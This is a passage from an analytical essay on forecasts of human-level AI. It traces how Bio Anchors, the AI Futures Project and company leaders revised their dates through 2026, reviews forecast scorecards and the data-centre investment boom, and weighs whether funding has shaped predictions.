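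Later versions brought the date forward. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which shifted the model's median from 2053 to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem, describes John Crox's comparison of the assumptions with what had happened since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had expected the effective computing power behind the best systems to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Closing a trillion-fold gap would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the measured one. With the measured rate, Davidson's model gives 2030.

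Cotra was nearly right about budgets and the price of chips, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on one paper, which measured how much less computing later programs needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. Matching AlexNet was already easy by 2020, and progress on hard problems was faster. She then assumed even slower progress than the paper had found, because she doubted that gains on narrow tasks would carry over. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. But she entered her estimate as a single number rather than a range, so the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

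Transformative AI has not arrived, so anyone who calls the forecast twenty years too late is judging it against newer forecasts. Someone who takes the comparison with the Industrial Revolution literally and expects the world economy to grow by 20% or 30% a year can still defend a date in the 2040s.

The critics' more practical complaint is about money. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* argues that Open Philanthropy and its allies held poorly founded views about timelines, with Cotra's estimate as the leading example, and that these views "were in control of funding". A founder in 1960 had a reason to offer ARPA an early date, but in this case the sponsor, Open Philanthropy, produced the date itself, and its critics thought it was too late.

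## The investment boom and the forecasts of 2024 to 2026

Private investment in AI fell in 2022 and 2023, then rose to sums that no earlier boom had approached. Most of the new money pays for data centres, buildings full of specialised chips where companies train AI models and run them for customers. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. These totals include some spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. He estimates that American data centres will absorb $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of national income than the country spent on its canals, railways or motorways.

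Capital spending was still accelerating in late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier. Without adjusting for inflation, the four companies spent about as much every three hours as the US government spent on AI research in all of 1988 ($274 million). Their plans for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. In November the AI company Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

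The effect on the American economy has been much smaller than these sums suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the extra spending by people whose shares had risen in value brings his estimate to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that these estimates come from one model.

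### One group's forecasts, 2018 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, have each given dates for AGI over several years. They now use the term for an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task, which they also call Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Of the group's milestones, this is the closest to human-level AI. It is harder in one way, since most people are not top experts, and easier in another, since it leaves out physical work. These are their median forecasts:

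| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

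The oldest entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of AI matching people by 2040, which the group later said "maybe means something like" a median of 2070. His date of 2030 was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. Even so, he moved his median decades closer before ChatGPT came out and before most of the money was invested.

Lifland's date moved almost as far. In 2021 he settled on 2060, after discounting forecasts of early dates because he thought people who worked on AI and its dangers were biased towards them. In July 2022 he moved to 2050 after AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 he had moved to 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but guesses that progress had again been faster than he expected.

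In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast was between four and five years away. In January 2026 it was about five years away, so the date had come no closer in three years.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year. Their medians were later because they also gave some weight to dates far beyond 2027. Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his date from 2027 to 2030, but they were comparing his most likely year with his median. His median had moved by about two years.

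Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had persuaded him that AI might do well on tests of AI research and still need more time to do the real work. Kokotajlo thought he was more willing to believe this because larger training runs had recently brought smaller gains. In August he moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

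Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, explains why he moved his predicted date for AGI later, using a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, and in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days. Although this was faster than before, Greenblatt had seen good arguments for a much larger jump that year, and it did not happen.

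Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its model after outside criticism and partly because of evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. By November his date was 2035. None of these reasons involved funding, and both men moved their dates later while the largest technology companies were spending more than ever.

### Why they moved earlier in 2026

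Forecasts began to move earlier again in April, when the AI Futures Project revised its dates for the Automated Coder, its milestone for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had kept to the fast trend in METR's measure, and both men lowered their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

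Lowering the requirement shows how much the forecast depends on judgement. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the group admitted in August that there might be no such number. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

For his version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026 and would be 20 for an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method uses the amount above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive after about 21 months, in the spring of 2028.

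The starting value is the weak point. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was an underestimate, whereas Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.2 makes the date about a year later, and 4 makes it about eight months earlier.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs to fit what they already believed. From August the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some members had not assumed this before, so the earlier forecasts are not strictly comparable.

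### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group made its largest change of 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The members put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

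Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had unusual access to the company and estimated that it was progressing at about twice its historical rate, although they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

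The group tried several ways of turning the new figure into a date. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report for their own work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Nearly all of these estimates start from information about one company in one autumn, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

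Outsiders cannot check the estimate that moved these forecasts most, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report. METR says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The revision was based on how much AI speeds up software research, which months earlier had been one of the measures furthest behind the group's scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the group estimated that AI was giving software researchers only 17% of the help the scenario had predicted by then. In November, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI began to help researchers much more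 within a year, or nobody can yet measure this help well, or both.

Other forecasters accepted the direction of the change more readily than the date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz thought many people were only then making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration.

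Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed more strongly in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The two differ most over whether AI that improves its own software could produce years of progress within months on existing computers. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

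### Company leaders' dates

In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before the end of the American presidential term in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2027. None of these dates had passed by December 2026. The three men run companies that need investors, which is a reason to discount their dates, but they also know more than outsiders about unreleased models.

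Some company leaders' predictions have already failed. Elon Musk told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of 2025 the best AI still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in the OSWorld test, which include adding page numbers to a document.

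Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but this did not happen across the software industry as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that such errors by company leaders were usually small. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Musk's predictions of human-level AI do not fit this pattern, since he was still making them a year before the deadline.

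### What the scorecards found

Todd, a writer on AI, found that almost everyone except AI company leaders had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI researchers came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had argued in a March 2025 article that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Critics accused him of believing the companies' hype, but about half of his forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low, and the rest were roughly on track.

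Epoch AI analysed a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Survey, for end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
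| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | Survey, for end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | Survey, for end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | Survey, for end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Survey, for end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath | Todd, for end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
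| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | Todd, for end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters, for end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey's respondents were close on most of the tests but slightly overestimated the result on software repair. They underestimated revenue by almost half. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

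Todd made his forecasts after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, and gives two reasons why they were too low. He had assumed progress, which sped up in 2024, might fall back to the older, slower trend. He had also misread how scores rise. On these tests, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so steady improvement looks slow at first and then very fast.

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts ran its fourth survey, of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI system to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people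 who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

The errors in these scorecards are not independent. If AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasts for every test will be too low, so ten low forecasts may reflect a single mistake. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Still, the results suggest that people who make forecasts during a boom don't always expect too much.

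### What tests and revenue leave open

The only forecasts of human-level AI in the scorecards that have come due are failures such as Musk's. The scorecards otherwise cover test scores, sales and other measures over a year or two. People can be right about all of these and still disagree by decades about human-level AI. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected it by 2030 were no better at forecasting than those who expected it later, and possibly slightly worse.

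One reason is that test tasks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, has seven problems with quick feedback and a clear measure of success. A score of 1 matches human experts, and by the end of 2025 the best AI had reached 1.13. But researchers at a laboratory share millions of lines of code and often must decide which problem to work on. As Epoch AI points out, a good score does not imply that AI can do their jobs. Lifland and Erdil could therefore expect the same test scores and draw different conclusions, because Erdil considers the scores weaker evidence about real work.

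Revenue is better evidence than test scores in one respect, because customers pay for real work. But they will also pay a great deal for a tool with large gaps in its abilities. DEC's expert system saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year, even though it could only configure DEC's computers. Modern AI models are much more general, but the same caution still applies to a lesser degree.

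The AI Futures Project uses revenue to predict when the Automated Coder milestone will be reached, and it lists weaknesses in this method. A company can earn more without a better model by shifting computers from research to customers or by raising its profit margins. The method also requires a guess about how much a company would earn on reaching the milestone. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the group assumed this growth would soon slow to five- or sevenfold a year.

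### The sceptics and the bubble

Thomas Haigh continued his history of AI in a 2025 column for Communications of the ACM, and in its subtitle he asks whether the field has moved from "engines of logic to engines of bullshit". He uses "bullshit" in a philosopher's sense, to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so its fluency is poor evidence that what it writes is correct or that it understands anything. Someone who shares this view can fairly suspect that people are mistaking an impressive demonstration for general intelligence, as they did with the translation program of 1954.

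The results of 2026 partly answer this objection. A computer can check OpenAI's proof about fluid flow line by line, so nobody has to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Software that runs and passes its tests offers similar but weaker evidence. Developers can let a model produce many plausible attempts and keep only those that pass. The objection is stronger for the large share of human work that has no quick check, such as choosing a business strategy or judging a history essay.

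Other sceptics think the technology may be real but the investment excessive. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the five companies for the first time plan to spend more in a year, 2026, than their operations generate in cash, so they increasingly depend on leases, joint ventures and private loans. He warns that these arrangements can hide debts and leave lenders relying on a few tenants, and that the chips may soon be obsolete.

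Investors have started to react. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October 2026, cutting its market value by $500 billion, after its profits and sales disappointed, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running and investing in the business, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

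In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, about an eighth of what the five companies planned to spend in 2026. At the end of 2025 the ratio, with xAI included, was about a thirteenth. The comparison is rough because data centres last for years and serve many other customers, but it suggests that revenue has grown faster than spending. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. This evidence makes a bubble less certain but doesn't rule one out, since investors can overpay for shares in companies whose products sell well.

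The third complaint is that AI has done little for productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effects on national productivity appear small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman sees some signs of a gain "if you squint".

Carollo and colleagues also explain why this is weak evidence about what AI can do. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and technologies of this type need years of new products and reorganised work before they raise output. The researchers expect large and lasting gains eventually. Weak productivity also didn't surprise the people who predicted early dates for human-level AI. Todd had written in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. But a machine that could do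 nearly every job should raise national output fairly soon, so this complaint becomes stronger the longer productivity stays flat.

### Would a crash stop technical progress?

In Furman's simulation, if the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That is far from a recession, though he questions whether a crash would be as orderly as the model assumes. The simulation covers output and jobs, not whether AI would keep improving.

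Some of what the boom has paid for would still be useful after a crash. About a third of the cost of an AI data centre goes on buildings and power supply, which last a long time. The chips become outdated much faster, but their owners would have good reason to keep running them, and laboratories could probably rent them for less. When the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended, investors lost fortunes, but internet traffic kept growing through the cables they had paid for. The Lisp machines of the 1980s AI boom were less useful afterwards, because ordinary workstations soon did the same job for less money.

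The leading laboratories also depend less on sponsors than McCarthy did in 1975 or the expert-systems companies did in 1987. They have large revenues, and Anthropic has its $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on their first day of trading even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows. One day's trading is weak evidence, but in the 1980s strong and weak AI companies lost funding together, and that had not happened by November 2026.

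A crash would mainly slow the growth in computing power. Developers have improved their models partly by using more computing power each year, and they could not keep increasing it if lenders stopped financing new data centres. Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected progress to slow as computing power and the number of researchers grew more slowly, and a crash would make that happen sooner. Smaller companies would suffer first, along with laboratories whose partners had borrowed heavily to build data centres for them.

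How much a crash in investment would delay human-level AI depends on when it would otherwise have arrived. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, most of the necessary computers already exist or are under construction, and a crash that year might cause little delay. If Erdil's 2040 is closer, progress needs more than another decade of investment, and losing a few years of it could cause a long delay. A crash would also test their main disagreement, which is about how far AI can improve itself without a growing supply of chips.

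## Whether money moved the predictions

Predictions made in the 1960s and the mid-2020s, when sponsors were generous, put human-level AI the fewest years away, as one would expect if money brings predicted dates forward. But people published almost no predictions of human-level AI during the boom of the 1980s, and dozens in the lean years after it.

### The periods side by side

| Period | Funding | Who gave dates for human-level AI | Typical years ahead | What became of the dates |
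|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1970 | Rising, mostly from ARPA | A few prominent men, five of whose forecasts are in the best-known collection | 10 to 35 | All have passed |
| 1966 to 1974 | Cut for machine translation and in Britain, tighter terms at DARPA | 67 researchers in one survey | 40 to 50 | 59% chose dates that have passed |
| 1980s | Rising steeply | Moravec and Waltz, with three forecasts between 1971 and 1992 | About 10 in the 1970s, over 30 in the 1980s | The early dates have passed |
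| 1988 to 2011 | Scarce | Futurists, then researchers in interviews and small surveys | 15 to 35 | Most are still open |
| 2012 to 2023 | Rising until 2021, then falling | Hundreds or thousands of researchers in each large survey | 45 in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 | Still open |
| 2024 to 2026 | Rising faster than ever | Company leaders and forecasting groups | Mostly 1 to 10 | Musk's have passed, most others are open |

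The fourth column mixes dates that people volunteered with dates they gave when asked, so small differences between rows mean little. The best measurements cover 2012 to 2023. During the first six years of surveys, the predicted date hardly moved while investment multiplied.

The division of AI's history into summers and winters is partly a convention. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) collects 16 published charts of these periods and rescales each to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest. The charts show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none includes the research boom of those years in the Semantic Web, a plan to publish information online in a form that programs could reason about. The rescaling also hides how deep each winter was, because a chart's lowest point becomes −10 whether its author drew a small dip or a collapse. The charts are therefore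 better evidence of how people describe AI's history than of what happened to funding.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner introduced the best-known picture of booms and disappointments, the hype cycle, in 1995. As Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain, it adds two curves together. One is bell-shaped and stands for excitement, which spreads quickly and fades when people discover a technology's limits. The other is S-shaped and stands for the technology itself, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The sum has five stages:

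1. An innovation trigger, when a new technology attracts attention.
2. A peak of inflated expectations.
3. A trough of disillusionment, when projects fail and investment drops.
4. A slope of enlightenment, as people find realistic uses.
5. A plateau of productivity, when the technology is in ordinary use.

The curve is less reliable than Gartner implies by offering it to companies as a guide to what to invest in and when. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases, and their results did not fully agree with Gartner's reports. They thought the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery was still worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

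Expert systems followed the curve fairly well, from a craze through a collapse to a smaller, steady market. AI as a whole does not, because it is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own history. Some techniques have followed the curve more than once, including software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that information-based companies that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. By December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive was predicting that agents would take over the logic of business software.

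If a technology can go through the curve several times, the curve fits almost any history and does little to predict what comes next. It also doesn't measure when people expected human-level AI. Expectations of expert systems could peak in the 1980s without anyone expecting a machine with a human range of abilities.

Joly and Le Renard (2021) give a simpler reason for the disappointments, one that fits self-driving cars well. A technological promise can take decades to fulfil, and its promoters often have to oversell it to win support. Sponsors can then lose patience, even if the technology eventually works.

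### Four explanations

Money and early predictions might go together for at least four reasons. Money could raise people's expectations, or researchers could name early dates in order to win money. An impressive demonstration could attract money and change people's forecasts at the same time. Or most people's opinions could stay the same while different people do the talking. Each reason implies something about the 1980s, the 1990s and 2025:

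| Explanation | The 1980s boom | The 1990s | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raises expectations | Many early dates: fails | Few early dates: fails | Earlier dates: fails |
| Researchers name early dates to win money | Few dates, because AI products were selling: fits | Early dates from researchers short of grants: fails | Early dates from people raising capital: fits |
| Demonstrations raise both | More money and earlier dates after XCON: right about money only | Little money and few early dates: right about money only | Dates that follow test results: fits |
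| Different people speak | Few public forecasts from people interested in human-level AI: fits | New speakers with new dates: fits | Each forecaster's date stays put: fails |

None of the four gets all three periods right.

### Money as a cause of optimism

Sarma and colleagues describe technology companies' spending on AI as an implicit forecast, since the companies lose their own money if they are wrong. But they also point out that the biggest spenders often predict the earliest dates, so the spending does not independently confirm the predictions. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival or has few other attractive uses for so much cash.

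The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists sustained investment, shorter expert timelines and faster technical progress as converging signs that AI could transform society within years. If investors and experts influence each other, the first two signs are not fully independent.

Money can also be a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because it pays for computers and researchers. A forecaster who moves the date earlier after learning that budgets are growing faster than expected is usually using evidence correctly, not showing bias. In Cotra's model, faster growth in spending led to an earlier date.

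The strongest support for this explanation is the size of the recent change. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others, but that does not explain a fall from 50 years ahead to seven. Investment grew enormously over the same years, but so did the abilities of AI, and comparing the first year with the last cannot separate their effects on the forecasts.

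The 1980s are evidence against the idea that money influenced the predictions. That evidence may be weak, because most of the money then went to narrow products and so gave nobody a reason to expect general intelligence. OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, by contrast, had AGI research as its stated purpose. But if only money for general intelligence matters, 2025 is harder to explain, because such money was more plentiful than ever that year and Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later. Nor does this distinction explain the 1990s, when Moravec and Vinge published early dates without a boom to encourage them.

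### Early dates as a way to win money

In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s, Haigh argues that AI's health as a field depended on researchers' ability to convince rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, admitted to Fortune magazine in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Winston also worried that the new fad for AI would create romantic expectations and end in disappointment, as had happened before.

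Winston attributed exaggeration to scarce money, which reverses the usual story. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues nearly the opposite about AI today, that plentiful funding combined with pressure for quick returns encourages researchers to exaggerate the speed of their work. Both could be true, in which case the amount of funding cannot show when to expect exaggeration. It may depend instead on how much a researcher stands to gain from the next sponsor's decision.

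Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Macdonald made an optimistic promise about machine translation when his project had no government money, but Michie published his colleagues' late dates while his own laboratory was under threat. Winston did not say that the exaggerations were about dates, and they may have been about how much the existing programs could do.

The idea that researchers promise human-level AI soon when they need funding fails most clearly in the years after the expert-systems bust, when grants were scarce but most researchers avoided the subject. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls finishing a PhD in 1990 and being told not to put "artificial intelligence" on job applications. The explanation fits the 1990s if we add that exaggeration works only while sponsors are willing to believe it, but adding this condition after seeing the result makes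 the fit weak evidence.

The explanation fits the company leaders of 2025 better, since they needed capital and predicted early dates. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that changing timelines "often reflect funding cycles", competition and the need to stay ahead. The paper lists dates given by several leaders but does not compare them with the times when their companies were raising money.

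Shane Legg, who is on that list, is a poor example of money moving a prediction. In 2008 he predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and in 2011 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. By then he had investors to please, yet his date was, if anything, slightly later. He may have believed it all along. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to start a company to build it, so early dates would be common among founders even if none of them exaggerated.

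### The sociology of expectations

Some sociologists study how predictions affect the present, whether or not they come true. This approach is called the sociology of expectations, and it developed largely through studies of technologies other than AI. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) used examples such as the worldwide race for high-definition television to argue that promises turn into requirements. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, governments and companies feel they have to develop it. Japan's Fifth Generation project had this effect on AI, since other governments responded with their own programmes before anyone knew whether its promise was realistic.

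Later work includes an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Nerlich (2017) quotes an influential article from this school, which describes expectations as "attracting the interest of necessary allies", including investors, regulators and users. On this view, a researcher who predicts human-level AI in twenty years is also attracting allies. Pessimistic predictions can do the same. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have been so popular, and links their popularity to how sponsors direct and fund research.

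The most useful study for judging predictions is about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers and held discussions with members of the public. They used an idea called the certainty trough. People who produce scientific knowledge are uncertain about it because they see the problems in the laboratory, and outsiders who oppose the technology are uncertain for other reasons. People in between, who use the knowledge without producing it, are the most confident.

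Scientists can move between these positions. Brown and Michael found that researchers who were cautious about their own results made confident claims when they were looking for investment. These researchers didn't necessarily feel any contradiction. A researcher's forecast may therefore depend on the audience.

Claude Shannon may be an example from AI. His remarks to the 1961 panel were cautious, but in a statement from the same year, quoted by Mitchell, he confidently expected a laboratory to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. Shannon was not obviously asking for money on either occasion, and a science-fiction robot need not have human-level intelligence. Still, either statement alone would give a misleading idea of his views.

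Brown and Michael also warn of a circular argument. People often treat high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, then explain the high hopes by its youth. Similarly, if early predictions are part of how we define an AI boom, finding them in booms proves nothing. The 1980s are a useful test because the money, trade shows and start-ups are enough to call that period a boom without any predictions of human-level AI.

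The weakness of this approach is that almost any prediction can have helped someone recruit allies. Showing that a promise was useful does not show that its author made it for that reason, or that it was wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves proposes the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them. The term fits the old forecasts, which looked twenty years or more ahead, better than the current ones, because predictions of human-level AI by 2027 can soon be checked.

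### Demonstrations and Mitchell's fallacies

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a demonstration moving predictions. After its release, the date by which surveyed researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Most of them had little to gain from giving an early date. Older demonstrations also created large expectations. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer based on Rosenblatt's perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

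AlexNet brought a great deal of money into AI after 2012, but by 2022 it had not visibly changed researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI. XCON also attracted money without prompting early predictions. It was plainly a program for configuring computers, whereas ChatGPT could attempt almost anything a user typed. A demonstration seems to change predictions mainly when people can see the system handle many kinds of task.

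What people expected beforehand also matters. In 2025, Greenblatt moved his date later despite fast progress, because he had thought a larger jump was possible. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier when new models beat their expectations. Spending rose throughout. Of the four explanations, prior expectations best fit the changes that forecasters explained at the time, although forecasters may prefer to credit evidence rather than excitement.

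A demonstration can mislead people who have no financial motive at all. Mitchell blames repeated overconfidence about AI on four fallacies:

1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so any success is a step towards human-level AI.
2. Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and hard ones are hard.
3. A program has the human ability that its makers name it after.
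4. Intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

The first, which Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, is the most important for predictions. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Danny Hillis learned the same lesson as a student at MIT in the 1970s. He recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", because the methods behind them did not work well on larger problems.

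Mitchell gives three later examples of programs that people called first steps towards general intelligence: Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 now looks different from the other two. Deep Blue could play only chess, and its methods were little help with language, but developers enlarged networks like GPT-3 and trained them further, and the resulting models write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Doubting that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence was reasonable in 2021 and is much harder now, though nobody has shown that the same path leads all the way to human-level AI.

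Mitchell's fallacy about easy and hard tasks has held up best. In September 2026 OpenAI published its system's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, about 28 years before the median date in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Researchers had once predicted that a machine would fold laundry as well as a shop employee by 2022, but no machine could do so by the end of that year. However, Mitchell also listed holding a conversation among the tasks that are easy for people and hardest for machines, and language models now do it well. The list of hard tasks changes, so it is risky to base a late predicted date for human-level AI on any one of them.

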